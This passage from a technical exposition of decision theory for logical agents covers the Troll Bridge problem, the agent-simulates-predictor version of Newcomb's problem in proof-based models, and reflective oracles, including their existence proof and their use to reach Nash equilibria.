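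The error is clearer in a probabilistic agent, because it could accept a small risk. Suppose the agent assigns probability zero to anything PA refutes. It crosses if it assigns probability zero to crossing, stays if it assigns probability zero to staying, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected payoff, staying if they are equal. The troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses because it assigned probability zero to crossing. Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to −10, and the agent crosses. Its expected payoff for crossing was −10, which is worse than staying, so it crossed because it assigned probability zero to crossing, and the bridge blows up. Löb's theorem again turns this argument into a proof that crossing leads to −10.

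The size of the loss makes no difference. If the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001 and a safe crossing still meant a gain of 10, the agent would refuse to cross, because it is certain that crossing would end in the explosion. It is certain of this even though it should think its own logic is very probably consistent.

Experience doesn't help either. Suppose the agent sometimes crosses at random, and the troll counts a random crossing as crossing for a dumb reason. Demski reports, without giving the proof, that an agent based on logical induction (a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements) may cross safely many times, collecting 10 each time, before it finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing. A learner that does no logical reasoning can do better, because it keeps crossing if it starts out confident enough that crossing is good.

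One commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because the agent would cross only if it had proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do, so it should not cross. Demski answered with an analogy to chess. A player considering an unusual move should work out what follows on the board, without assuming that anyone who makes the move must be mad and will play badly afterward. Otherwise the player may reject the move through circular reasoning, avoiding it only because it looks insane and thinking it insane only because they avoid it.

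Dropping the chicken rule would bring back the ordinary spurious proofs, which Demski considers much more common than troll bridges. Ranking conditionals by proof length also fails, since Eisenstat devised Troll Bridge as a counterexample to that idea. Demski leaves open whether a full account of logical counterfactuals could reject both kinds of bad proof, or whether Troll Bridge must be accepted as too hard, leaving agents that reason logically vulnerable to it.

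## When the agent and its predictor predict each other

Slepnev's agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* takes one box in Newcomb's problem because it proves what each action yields. Its task is easy because the world program runs the agent's own code to decide whether to fill the opaque box. In April 2010, Gary Drescher proposed a harder version, now known as *agent simulates predictor*. The predictor relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power instead of running the agent, while the agent, which uses UDT, can simulate the predictor in full.

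The agent runs the simulation and learns whether the opaque box is full. It now assigns that prediction probability 1, whichever action it supposes itself to take. Taking both boxes therefore looks $1,000 better than taking one, whatever the prediction. The predictor can follow this reasoning without simulating anything, so it foresees that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the opaque one empty. The simulation and the prediction are both accurate, and the agent gets $1,000.

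Nozick gave an argument for each choice when he published Newcomb's problem in 1969, as *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts. UDT normally follows the argument for taking one box, but an agent that can work out the prediction follows the argument for taking both.

### Slepnev's model

Slepnev formalised the problem in *Example decision theory problem* (2011). In the discussion there, Drescher credits Wei Dai and others with earlier Prisoner's Dilemma examples of the same difficulty.

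In Slepnev's model, both programs search for proofs. The agent searches all proofs up to length M and takes the action with the highest proven payoff. The predictor searches only up to a much smaller length N, but its formal system has an extra axiom, that the agent's system is consistent. The predictor can then reason as follows:

1. The agent has enough time to simulate the predictor, so it will find a proof that the opaque box contains X dollars, for some X.
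2. It will therefore find proofs that one box yields X and that both yield X + 1,000.
3. Suppose it still takes one box. Then it must have found another proof, that one box yields more than X + 1,000.
4. The agent's system can verify that the agent takes one box, so it proves two different payoffs and is inconsistent. The extra axiom rules this out.
5. So the agent takes both boxes.

The predictor never needs to know X to reach this conclusion. It leaves the opaque box empty, which makes X zero.

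One commenter objected that the problem doesn't specify what the predictor does if it finds no proof either way. In a later version, the predictor leaves the box empty in that case. That version also replaces the extra axiom with two standard formal systems, PA and ZFC. ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice) is the usual foundation of mathematics. It proves everything that PA proves, and also that PA is sound.

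### The lemma

The later version depends on a lemma about programs with a limited running time. Let P be a program that outputs 1 or 2, and suppose ZFC has a short proof that P finishes within some number of steps.

Then ZFC has a short proof of "P outputs 1 if and only if PA proves that P outputs 1".

"Short" means roughly log N characters, where N is the limit in P's code, because the proof has to contain little more than the number N. Checking every proof of N characters takes something like 100^N steps, but the expression 100^N is hardly longer to write than N.

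The two directions need different arguments:

- If PA proves that P outputs 1, then P outputs 1, because PA is sound. ZFC proves this in general, so P's running time doesn't matter.
- If P outputs 1, PA can prove it by writing out the run. This proof may be enormous, since a run of T steps can require T descriptions of a memory with up to T symbols in it. ZFC doesn't have to write the proof out, only to prove that it exists.

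PA can establish the second direction by itself. By Löb's theorem, it cannot prove the first when P actually outputs 2, but ZFC can.

### Agent trusts predictor

In the first case, the predictor has unlimited time and the agent has the stronger axioms. The predictor searches all proofs in PA until it proves either that the agent takes one box or that the agent takes both. It fills the opaque box only if it proves that the agent takes one box.

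The agent searches all ZFC proofs of up to N characters for one showing that some action yields $1,001,000. If it finds none, it repeats the search for $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It takes the action in the first proof it finds. If all four searches fail, it takes both boxes.

For large enough N, the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000:

1. The agent's running time is limited, so the lemma applies to the agent. ZFC briefly proves that the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does.
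2. The predictor fills the opaque box exactly when PA proves that the agent takes one box. So ZFC briefly proves that the opaque box is full if and only if the agent takes one box.
3. It follows that one box yields $1,000,000 and both yield $1,000. Both proofs are about log N characters long, so they fit within the limit.
4. The search for $1,001,000 fails. If it found a proof for some action, the agent would take that action, and ZFC could verify this from the finite run. ZFC would then prove two different payoffs, which is impossible if it is consistent. For the same reason, there is no proof within the limit that both boxes yield $1,000,000.
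5. The second search therefore finds the proof that one box yields $1,000,000, and the agent takes one box.
6. PA proves this by writing out the run. The predictor finds the proof and fills the box.

The predictor's search always ends, even though it has no limit, because the agent's run is finite.

### Agent simulates predictor

In the second case, the two searches are swapped. The predictor searches ZFC proofs of up to N characters, and leaves the opaque box empty if it finds nothing. The agent searches all proofs in PA for the same four payoffs in the same order. Now the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000:

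1. The predictor's running time is limited, so the lemma now applies to the predictor. ZFC briefly proves that the predictor fills the box if and only if PA proves that it does, and likewise for leaving it empty.
2. Suppose the predictor fills the box. Then PA proves that it does, and therefore that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. The agent's first search finds this proof, so it takes both boxes.
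3. Suppose the predictor leaves the box empty. Then PA proves that it does, and therefore that both boxes yield $1,000 and one yields $0. The agent finds no proof of a higher payoff, so it again takes both boxes.
4. ZFC can carry out steps 2 and 3 in a short proof. For large N the predictor finds the resulting proof that the agent takes both boxes, and leaves the opaque box empty.

Steps 2 and 3 assume that the agent doesn't first find a misleading proof, such as a proof that taking one box yields $1,001,000. If it did, it would take one box without getting that amount, so PA would have proved something false. This argument rules out such proofs, and it works in ZFC because ZFC proves that PA is sound.

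PA proves "if the agent takes one box, it gets $0" but does not prove "if the agent takes one box, it gets $1,000,000". This is more worrying than if it had proved both or neither. If it had proved both, the conditionals would follow merely from the fact that the agent doesn't take one box, as with an ordinary spurious proof, and if it had proved neither, the agent would have no answer about what one box yields. Instead, the agent's only answer is $0, which counts against taking one box. Yet a program that always took one box would get $1,000,000 from the same predictor, because ZFC proves in a few lines what such a program does.

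### Computing power and axioms

| | Agent trusts predictor | Agent simulates predictor |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent searches** | ZFC, up to N characters | PA, without limit |
| **Predictor searches** | PA, without limit | ZFC, up to N characters |
| **What the agent can prove** | the prediction will match its action | what the prediction is |
| **Result** | one box, $1,000,000 | both boxes, $1,000 |

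More computing power lets a program find another program's output by simulating it to the end, while stronger axioms let it prove that the other program's conclusions are true without simulating it. If the agent can't work out the prediction but can prove that it will be right, it treats the contents of the box as depending on its choice. If the agent can work out the prediction but can't prove in PA that whatever ZFC proves is true, it treats the contents as fixed.

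Taking away the second agent's computing power would not be enough. If its search were too short to follow the predictor's run, it would still have no proof that the prediction matches its action, so it would probably find nothing useful and take both boxes by default.

A slow agent can also lose money when the predictor uses no proofs. Suppose the predictor runs the agent for at most N steps and fills the opaque box only if the agent takes that box alone within that time. With an oracle that answers all questions about provability instantly, the agent needs few steps. If it can prove that it finishes within N steps, it can prove that the prediction will be right, so it takes only the opaque box.

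Without an oracle, the agent has to find the proof itself, and for most large N the search takes too long. Let N be a random number, with no description shorter than its binary digits. The predictor's code has to contain N, and a proof about the predictor has to include that code, so the proof is more than log₂ N bits long. There are about N strings of that length, so an agent that tries them in order takes more than N steps to find the proof, and by then the predictor has stopped. As with the bounded FairBots, only a designer who knew which proof to try first could avoid the delay.

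### The version with second-level oracles

The limit N makes the arguments untidy, because in each one we have to check that some proof fits within N. We can remove N by giving one program a halting oracle and the other a *second-level oracle*, which determines whether a program that uses a halting oracle halts.

A Π₁ statement has the form "every natural number has property φ", where a finite calculation can check φ for any given number. The consistency of PA is an example, since it means that no number encodes a PA proof of a contradiction. PA+Π₁ is PA with every true Π₁ statement added as an axiom. It includes PA+1, PA+2 and so on, because their extra axioms are all true Π₁ statements. No ordinary program can list the axioms of PA+Π₁, but a halting oracle can recognise them by determining whether a search for a counterexample ever stops. Determining whether a statement is provable in PA+Π₁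 takes a second-level oracle.

The new lemma concerns any statement φ built from Π₁ statements with "and", "or" and "not":

ZFC proves that φ is true if and only if PA+Π₁ proves φ.

ZFC proves that PA+Π₁ is sound, so φ is true if PA+Π₁ proves it. For the converse, we can write φ as a list of alternatives, each a conjunction of Π₁ statements and negations of Π₁ statements. If φ is true, at least one alternative is true, and PA+Π₁ proves every part of it, because its Π₁ statements are axioms and each negated statement has a counterexample that PA can check.

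In the first case, the agent uses modal UDT with a halting oracle for proofs in ZFC, and the predictor uses a second-level oracle for PA+Π₁. The agent's action depends only on which of a few searches fail, and "this search fails" is a Π₁ statement, so the lemma applies to "the agent takes one box". The agent proves that the prediction will match its action, takes one box and gets $1,000,000. If we swap the oracles and systems, the lemma applies to the predictor instead, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The arguments are the same as before, except that they don't involve proof lengths.

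### Is the problem fair?

One defence of the agent that takes both boxes is that it has no reason to trust the predictor. PA does not prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent can't rule out that the predictor is faulty, and therefore can't assume the prediction will match its choice.

The second-level version weakens this defence. If ZFC is consistent, its consistency is a true Π₁ statement and so an axiom of PA+Π₁. The agent that simulates the predictor can therefore prove that ZFC is consistent, but it still takes both boxes. It would need the stronger assurance that what ZFC proves about its own choice is true.

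A commenter on *Example decision theory problem* complained that the predictor's extra axiom gives it an unfair advantage, since the agent can't have a matching one. If two systems S and T each had an axiom that the other is consistent, both would be inconsistent. If S proved a contradiction, T could verify that proof, contradicting its own axiom that S is consistent, so T would be inconsistent too. This argument can be formalized in S, which has an axiom that T is consistent. S could therefore prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent. The same argument applies to T.

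The opposing view is that better deduction should never leave an agent worse off. A reply to *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem?* illustrates this with a bargaining game. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The human knows only that UDT predicts very well, so they write 9, expecting the agent to foresee this. The agent does, and its best reply is to write 1, so it gets $1 while the human, who is the weaker predictor, gets $9.

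Chris Leong, who asked the question in 2019, accepts that the stronger player can lose and regards this as an ordinary fact about dealing with other agents. He questions whether a decision theory should count as defective for failing this problem. In a fair problem, as the last section defined it, the payoff depends only on the agent's action. Here it also depends on how the agent reaches its decision, because the predictor can only follow reasoning that is simple enough. If an agent took one box, but its reasoning was too complicated for the predictor to prove that it would, the agent would find the box empty.

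The replies draw different conclusions. One lists three classes of fair problems for UDT and calls them basically equivalent: single-player games with a sequence of moves, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas of provability logic. The agent-simulates-predictor problem fits none of them, and the reply's writer had found no satisfactory class of fair problems for ordinary programs. Another reply makes the problem fair by repeating it many times. If the predictor learns from earlier rounds, it eventually predicts any consistent policy correctly, whatever code produces it, so only the policy matters.

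A third reply is that there is no point in a definition of fairness that excludes a problem some decision theory might solve. Leong suspected that a theory that did well on this problem would do badly on others. One answer to this was that an agent could first identify the kind of problem it faces, then apply whichever theory suits it. The difficulty is that the predictor must also be able to follow the reasoning that identifies the problem.

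Repeating the game answers the charge of unfairness, but it changes the problem, since the agent's choice now affects later predictions. For a single round, the argument from the constant program is better. The predictor rewards any agent that takes one box through reasoning it can follow, which the agent that simulates the predictor fails to do. The predictor doesn't penalize one-boxing or require an unusual style of reasoning.

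### Deciding before working out the prediction

For this agent, working out the prediction has the same effect as looking into the opaque box. We can therefore compare policies that specify an action for each prediction. With an accurate predictor, always taking one box yields $1,000,000 and always taking both yields $1,000. A contrary policy takes both boxes if the prediction is "one" and one box if it is "both", so every prediction about it is wrong. If the predictor fills the box with probability y when facing this policy, the average payoff is $1,001,000 × y. This is more than always taking one box yields only if y is greater than 1000/1001.

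An agent that chose its policy before simulating the predictor would therefore normally take one box. Nesov suggested that the agent decide quickly, using only a small part of its resources, so that the predictor has a chance to follow its reasoning. Slepnev thought this might lead to a solution but didn't know how to formalise it in general. A related suggestion was that the agent prove that relying on any proof longer than N yields only $1,000. Slepnev's agent could find such a proof, but it has no rule that would then make it ignore the longer proofs.

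In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski (2017) proposes that the agent choose its policy using the beliefs that logical induction gives early in its reasoning. The agent doesn't yet know what the predictor will do, so it can still believe that the prediction will match whatever policy it chooses, and it takes one box. But Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick" that offers no insight into the problem.

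## How a reflective oracle answers questions about programs that consult it

All programs consult the same reflective oracle, and it answers questions about all of them. The outcome therefore doesn't depend on which program has stronger axioms or more computing power, as it did in the last section. The oracle avoids the diagonal argument by reporting probabilities and sometimes answering at random (see the first section).

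### The query

Fallenstein and colleagues work with *probabilistic oracle machines*, which are Turing machines that can also flip a coin with any rational probability of heads and query an oracle O. A *query* is a pair (M, p), where M is a probabilistic oracle machine that halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1, and p is a rational number from 0 to 1. Roughly, the query represents the question of whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle's answer, O(M, p), is 0 or 1.

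O is *reflective* if it meets two conditions for every query:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p when it runs with O, then O(M, p) = 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p when it runs with O, then O(M, p) = 0.

When the probability is exactly p, neither condition applies, so O may answer 1, answer 0, or randomise between them in any proportion. We can read 1 as "at least p" and 0 as "at most p", so both answers are true in this case.

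M takes no input, but X can still ask about a program that does by building the input into M. To predict what Y does against X in the Prisoner's Dilemma, X builds a machine that runs Y on X's source code and outputs 1 if Y cooperates and 0 if Y defects. X then asks the oracle about that machine.

The oracle O may randomise its answer to a query (M, p), and it draws each answer independently, even when the same query is repeated. The probability that O answers 1 to each query therefore describes O completely.

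### Finding a probability by bisection

X can find the probability that M outputs 1 by asking the oracle about a series of thresholds. Suppose the probability is 0.3. X first asks about 0.5 and gets 0, so the probability is at most 0.5. Asking about 0.25 gives 1, so the probability lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Asking about 0.375 and then 0.3125 gives 0 both times, which narrows the range to between 0.25 and 0.3125. Each answer halves the range, so 20 queries determine the probability to within a millionth. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) points out that this search uses M's description but never runs M, so it doesn't matter how long M takes.

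The search works even if it queries the exact probability. Let M be a fair coin flip. The first query is at 0.5, and the oracle may answer it randomly. If the answer is 1, X searches between 0.5 and 1, every later answer is 0, and the range shrinks towards 0.5 from above. If the first answer is 0, the range shrinks towards 0.5 from below. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also notes that the search can be random and still converge to the correct value.

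X can estimate the probability as closely as it likes, but no fixed number of queries is guaranteed to tell X whether the probability is exactly 0.5 or slightly more. Wyeth and colleagues explain that the oracle avoids the diagonal contradiction this way, because a program with an exact test could apply the test to itself and do the opposite.

X learns M's exact probability in one case, when the same query returns 1 on one call and 0 on another. The answer can vary only if that probability equals p. Getting the same answer every time does not prove that the two differ, because the oracle may also answer consistently when they are equal.

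Bisection also lets X imitate M. X draws a random number u between 0 and 1, then bisects until the remaining range no longer contains u. It outputs 1 if u lies below the range and 0 if u lies above it. X therefore outputs 1 with exactly the same probability as M, without ever determining that probability. After k queries the range has width 1/2ᵏ, so u is still inside it with probability 1/2ᵏ. The average number of queries is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2.

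### Two programs that ask about themselves

In this notation, the contrary program from the first section is M = 1 − O(M, 0.5). It queries the oracle about whether M outputs 1 with probability above one half, then outputs the opposite of the answer. The self-confirming program, M = O(M, 0.5), makes the same query about itself and outputs the answer unchanged.

Let r be the probability that the oracle answers 1. The contrary program then outputs 1 with probability 1 − r and the self-confirming program does so with probability r. For each value of r, we can check whether the two conditions allow it:

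| r | Contrary program outputs 1 with probability | Allowed? | Self-confirming program outputs 1 with probability | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, so r must be 1 | no | 0, so r must be 0 | yes |
| between 0 and 0.5 | more than 0.5, so r must be 1 | no | less than 0.5, so r must be 0 | no |
| 0.5 | 0.5, so r is free | yes | 0.5, so r is free | yes |
| between 0.5 and 1 | less than 0.5, so r must be 0 | no | more than 0.5, so r must be 1 | no |
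| 1 | 0, so r must be 0 | no | 1, so r must be 1 | yes |

For the contrary program, r can only be 0.5. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) observe in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query with a fair coin flip. The contrary program then outputs 1 half the time, and another program that estimates this probability by bisection correctly gets one half.

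The forecast of M's output probability is the threshold at which the oracle's answers change, not the probability that the oracle answers 1 at that threshold. The two happen to agree when the contrary program asks about the threshold 0.5, but they differ when it asks about 0.9. By the same reasoning as before, the program's probability of outputting 1 must equal the threshold, so 1 − r = 0.9. The oracle therefore answers 1 only 10% of the time, although the program outputs 1 in 90% of its runs.

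For the self-confirming program, r can be 0, 0.5 or 1, and neither the program's code nor the two conditions favour one of these values. The same happens with two programs that copy each other, the example that led *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* to give its module an order of preference. If X outputs O(Y, 0.5) and Y outputs O(X, 0.5), then both always output 0, both always output 1, or each outputs 1 half the time. In the third case the calls are independent, so the two programs make different moves in half of their matches. A reflective oracle doesn't take an order of preference as an input, so which of the three cases occurs depends on the oracle itself.

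### Why the calls must be independent

Suppose instead that the oracle gave every program the same random answer to the same query. In Matching Pennies, the first player might choose its side by calling O(N, 0.5) for some machine N whose output probability is exactly 0.5. The second player could make the same call, learn which side the first had picked, and win every time by picking the other. With independent calls, the second player learns only the first player's probabilities. The post *a correlated analogue of reflective oracles* studies a version in which answers may be correlated, which leads to a different kind of equilibrium.

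Independence also affects programs that repeat a query. Let D be a program that calls O(D, 0.5) twice and outputs 1 only if both answers are 0. If r is the probability that a call returns 1, D outputs 1 with probability (1 − r)². r can't be 0, because D would then always output 1 and the oracle would have to answer 1, and the reverse argument rules out r = 1. D's probability of outputting 1 must therefore equal the threshold, so (1 − r)² = 0.5 and r = 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293. This is irrational, even though D's code and the threshold use only rational numbers. If both calls returned the same random answer, D would behave like the contrary program, and r would be 0.5.

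### Why such an oracle exists

The definition is circular. The right answers depend on what programs output, which depends in turn on the answers. It isn't obvious that any oracle meets the two conditions for all queries at once. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one does. They describe a candidate oracle by two functions:

- query(M, p) is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to (M, p).
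- eval(M) is the probability that M outputs 1.

For the proof, the description of a machine includes the current contents of its tapes. After one step of computation, M is therefore a new machine N. At first, the functions can assign any numbers from 0 to 1, even if these contradict each other. A map f then takes each candidate (query, eval) to a set of corrected candidates (query′, eval′), which are all those that obey these rules:

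1. query′(M, p) is 1 if eval(M) is greater than p, and 0 if it is less. If the two are equal, query′(M, p) can be any number from 0 to 1.
2. If M's first step is an ordinary one that leads to N, then eval′(M) = eval(N).
3. If M first flips a coin that leads to N with probability c and to N′ otherwise, then eval′(M) = c × eval(N) + (1 − c) × eval(N′).
4. If M first calls the oracle, and the answer 1 leads to N and the answer 0 to N′, the same formula applies. The number c is now the value that query gives for this call.
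5. If M has halted, eval′(M) is its output. If that output is neither 0 nor 1, eval′(M) can be any number from 0 to 1.

A *fixed point* of f is a candidate that belongs to its own set of corrections. Such a candidate already obeys all five rules.

The contrary program shows why f has to return a set. For this program, the rules give r the new value 1 if r is below 0.5 and 0 if r is above 0.5. If r = 0.5 also led to a single value, either 0 or 1, no r would equal its new value. On a graph, the rule would jump from 1 to 0 without touching the diagonal, where old and new values are equal. Allowing every value from 0 to 1 at r = 0.5 fills the gap with a vertical line, which crosses the diagonal at 0.5.

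Kakutani's fixed-point theorem covers set-valued maps of this kind. Because there are infinitely many queries, the proof needs the infinite-dimensional version that Ky Fan published in 1952. It has three requirements:

- **The candidates form a compact convex set in a suitable space.** (The technical term is a locally convex topological vector space.) "Convex" means that a weighted average of two candidates is also a candidate, which holds because an average of numbers from 0 to 1 is another such number. "Compact" means here that every infinite sequence of candidates has a subsequence in which each number converges, and that the limit is a candidate. A single number between 0 and 1 has this property, and Tychonoff's theorem extends it to infinitely many of them.
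- **f takes each candidate to a non-empty, closed and convex set.** The rules either fix a number or let it range over the whole interval from 0 to 1, so this holds.
- **f has a closed graph.** Take a sequence of candidates that converges, and a correction of each one, and suppose that the corrections converge too. Their limit must then be a correction of the limiting candidate.

The third requirement takes the most checking. The formulas in rules 2 to 4 still hold when we take limits on both sides. For rule 1, suppose eval(M) is greater than p in the limiting candidate. Then eval(M) is greater than p from some point in the sequence onwards, so query′(M, p) is 1 from that point and its limit is 1. The same argument works for values below p. If eval(M) equals p in the limit, rule 1 permits any value.

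By the theorem, f has a fixed point, whose eval numbers satisfy the rules. Fallenstein and colleagues show by induction on the number of steps T that these numbers are also the machines' true output probabilities. They prove that eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within T steps, and at most one minus the probability that it outputs 0 within T steps. For T = 0, this only means that eval(M) is between 0 and 1. For each further step, rules 2 to 4 average the eval numbers of the possible next states, weighted by the probabilities that the machine reaches them. Rule 4 has the right weights because every call is independent of the earlier ones. As T grows, both bounds converge to the true probability that M outputs 1, provided M halts with probability one. Rule 1 then gives the two conditions in the definition, so the oracle is reflective.

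Leike and colleagues describe this proof as non-constructive, because it shows that a reflective oracle exists without giving a way to find one, and they prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable. *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* goes in the other direction and uses reflective oracles to derive Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the counterpart of Kakutani's for continuous functions. This derivation is circular, because the proof that the oracles exist already relies on a fixed-point theorem.

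The proof still works if we fix some of the answers in advance and apply rule 1 only to the rest. For the self-confirming program, we can choose r = 0, 0.5 or 1 and fix matching answers at all other thresholds for that program. The program queries the oracle only about itself, so the remaining answers can't change its output. Each choice therefore extends to a complete reflective oracle, so reflective oracles are not unique.

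### Building a finite oracle from a game

A simpler construction is possible when we need answers to only finitely many queries. It applies to a list of n queries if each query's machine makes at most B oracle calls, all on queries from the list. Fallenstein and colleagues turn the list into a game with n(2B + 1) players, each of whom chooses 0 or 1. Every Nash equilibrium of this game gives an oracle that is reflective on the whole list. Jessica Taylor, one of Fallenstein's two coauthors, had announced a draft on this link in February 2015, in *Probabilistic Oracle Machines and Nash Equilibria*, under the username jessicata.

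Each query (M, p) gets one main player, B copy players and B auxiliary players. The main player's probability of choosing 1 becomes the oracle's probability of answering 1. Its payoff for choosing 0 is p, and its expected payoff for choosing 1 is the probability that M outputs 1 when the copy players' choices serve as the oracle's answers. In equilibrium, the main player satisfies the oracle's two conditions because it chooses 1 if this probability is greater than p and 0 if it is less. If the probability equals p, it may randomize between 0 and 1.

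The copy players are needed partly because M may make the same query several times, and each call needs an independent answer. They are also needed because M may query the oracle about itself. If the contrary program's main player answered the program's query directly, choosing 1 would make the program output 0, for a payoff of 0, whereas choosing 0 would give a payoff of 0.5. The main player would therefore always choose 0, and the oracle would answer 0 about a program that always outputs 1. When a copy player answers the query instead, the main player's choice doesn't affect the program's output.

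The auxiliary players force each copy to choose 1 with the same probability as its main player. A copy player scores 1 if it matches its auxiliary player, and 0 otherwise. The auxiliary player scores 1 if it matches the main player but the copy doesn't, and 0 otherwise. Let m be the probability that the main player chooses 1, and c the probability that the copy does.

1. The auxiliary player expects (1 − m)c from choosing 0 and m(1 − c) from choosing 1. The first is larger than the second by c − m.
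2. If c were greater than m, the auxiliary player would choose 0. The copy would then also choose 0, so c would be 0 and could not be greater than m.
3. If c were less than m, the auxiliary player would choose 1. The copy would then also choose 1, so c would be 1 and could not be less than m.
4. So c = m in every equilibrium.

The program D from above has one query and two calls, so its game has five players. The main player gets 0.5 if it chooses 0. If it chooses 1, it gets 1 when both copies choose 0, and 0 otherwise. In equilibrium it chooses 1 with probability 0.293, as before.

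Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium, and any algorithm that finds one also finds an oracle for the list. But the games quickly become large. A program that measures its own output probability with ten steps of bisection may query the oracle at any of 1,023 thresholds. Each threshold is a separate query, so the game has 1,023 × 21 = 21,483 players. The construction does not cover the method for imitating M, which needs two calls on average but has no upper limit on the number of calls.

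### Programs that may never halt

The definition so far covers only machines that halt with probability one. To cover machines that may run forever, Fallenstein and colleagues keep the first condition and change the second, so that O must answer 0 if M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p. For a machine that halts with probability one, this is equivalent to the original condition. The extended definition needs no new existence proof, because the bounds on eval(M) already hold for machines that may not halt.

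Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never halts. O must answer 1 for every threshold below 0.3 and 0 for every threshold above 0.5. Neither condition applies between 0.3 and 0.5. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, also requires a single cutoff q. O answers 1 below q and 0 above it, and may randomise only at q. In the example, q can be any number from 0.3 to 0.5.

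Bisection then converges to q, as if M output 1 with probability q and 0 with probability 1 − q. In effect, the oracle divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs. Leike and colleagues use a looser definition that allows random answers anywhere in the gap, so bisection can end at different points on different runs, and they take the average of these points.

Fallenstein's first oracle of this type answered 0 to every question about a program that might fail to halt with some oracle, according to jessicata (2015) in *Forum Digest*. Such an oracle could also decide whether any ordinary program T halts. We could write a program that runs T and outputs 1 if T finishes, then ask the oracle whether this program outputs 1 with probability greater than 0. The answer would be 1 if T halts and 0 if it doesn't. The current definition doesn't allow this test, because the oracle may give the same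 answers about a program that runs forever as about one that outputs 1.

Games with more than two moves need a further change. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, X could ask about three machines, one for each throw Y might make. The three probabilities add up to 1 if Y always halts, but if Y may run forever, the oracle could fill in the missing probability separately for each machine, and the total might not be 1. Wyeth and colleagues therefore give the oracle one cutoff for each possible output and require the cutoffs to add up to 1. They adapt the existence proof by restricting eval to probability distributions over the outputs.

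### What the answers leave out

X can't use the oracle to predict a single run of the contrary program. Imitating the program doesn't help, because the imitation makes its own random draws.

The oracle's answers also come without reasons. A proof-based module that predicts "C" has found a proof, which any program can check line by line. The oracle supplies nothing comparable, and sometimes there is no reason to give. If it always answers 1 to the self-confirming program's query, the program always outputs 1, but only because of that answer. The sentence H from the first section, which means "S proves H", resembles the self-confirming program, but Löb's theorem settles its case by showing that S proves H. Nothing similar selects one of the oracle's three possible answers to the program's query.

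A reflective oracle answers 0 or 1 to every query, even if the program in question never produces an output. It has no answer that means "don't know", whereas a proof-based module can return nothing. Suppose programs Y and Z simulate each other forever, so neither ever makes a move. If X asks about Y's move against Z, bisection may converge to a 70% chance of cooperation, and X cannot distinguish this number from a forecast about a program that halts.

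## Choosing actions with a reflective oracle

Fallenstein and colleagues give a rule for choosing between two actions that needs one oracle query and no payoff estimates. An agent could instead use bisection to estimate the expected payoff of each action, but if the payoffs were equal or nearly equal, no fixed number of queries would guarantee that it could tell which was higher.

### The one-call rule

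Call the actions 0 and 1. The agent has a machine W(a) that simulates the environment with the agent's action set to a and returns the outcome. W(a) can include the agent's uncertainty about the world, by first drawing one of the agent's hypotheses at random and then running that hypothesis as a program. A table gives each outcome a utility, a rational number from 0 to 1. Now let E be a machine that does the following:

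1. Run W(1) and W(0) once each, and look up the utilities u(1) and u(0) of the two outcomes.
2. Output 1 with probability (u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2, and otherwise output 0.

The difference u(1) − u(0) lies between −1 and 1, so adding 1 and halving always gives a valid probability. Over all the random events in W, E outputs 1 with probability above one half exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent's whole program is A = O(E, 0.5). It queries the oracle on whether E outputs 1 with probability above one half and returns the answer as its action.

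In an example by Fallenstein and colleagues, action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15. If the utilities are 1 and 0.75, E outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle must answer 0 and the agent gets $20. The rule also works when outcomes are random. Suppose action 0 always has a utility of 0.5, and action 1 has a utility of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. E then outputs 1 with probability 0.75 when action 1's utility is 1 and 0.25 when it is 0, which averages 0.55, so the oracle must answer 1. The oracle has to answer correctly however close this probability is to one half. If the two actions have exactly equal expected utility, it may answer at random without making the agent worse off.

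The agent makes one oracle call and stops, never running E or W itself, so any other program can run it without risk of an endless loop. W(a) can therefore contain other agents of the same type. With n > 2 actions, the agent compares action 0 with action 1, then the better of these with action 2, and so on, making n − 1 calls in total.

### Agents of this type play a Nash equilibrium

Suppose n such agents play a game, and a program F takes all their actions and returns the outcome. Agent i's machine Wᵢ(a) runs the other agents' programs to get their actions, then runs F on those actions with a as agent i's action. The other agents' programs query the oracle about machines that run agent i's program, so the code is circular, but quining makes it possible to write.

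Let sᵢ be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to agent i's query. Fallenstein and colleagues prove:

The probabilities s₁, …, sₙ form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle meets its two conditions on all n queries.

In a Nash equilibrium, each player gives positive probability only to actions that are best replies to the others' strategies. The oracle's conditions require the same thing, because it must answer 1 if action 1 is better and 0 if action 0 is better, and may randomise if they are equal. Players must also randomise independently, which they do because the oracle's calls are independent.

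Since a reflective oracle exists, agents of this type always play some Nash equilibrium. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs arises from some reflective oracle. We can fix the oracle's answers to the agents' queries at the equilibrium probabilities, then use the existence proof from the last section to choose its remaining answers.

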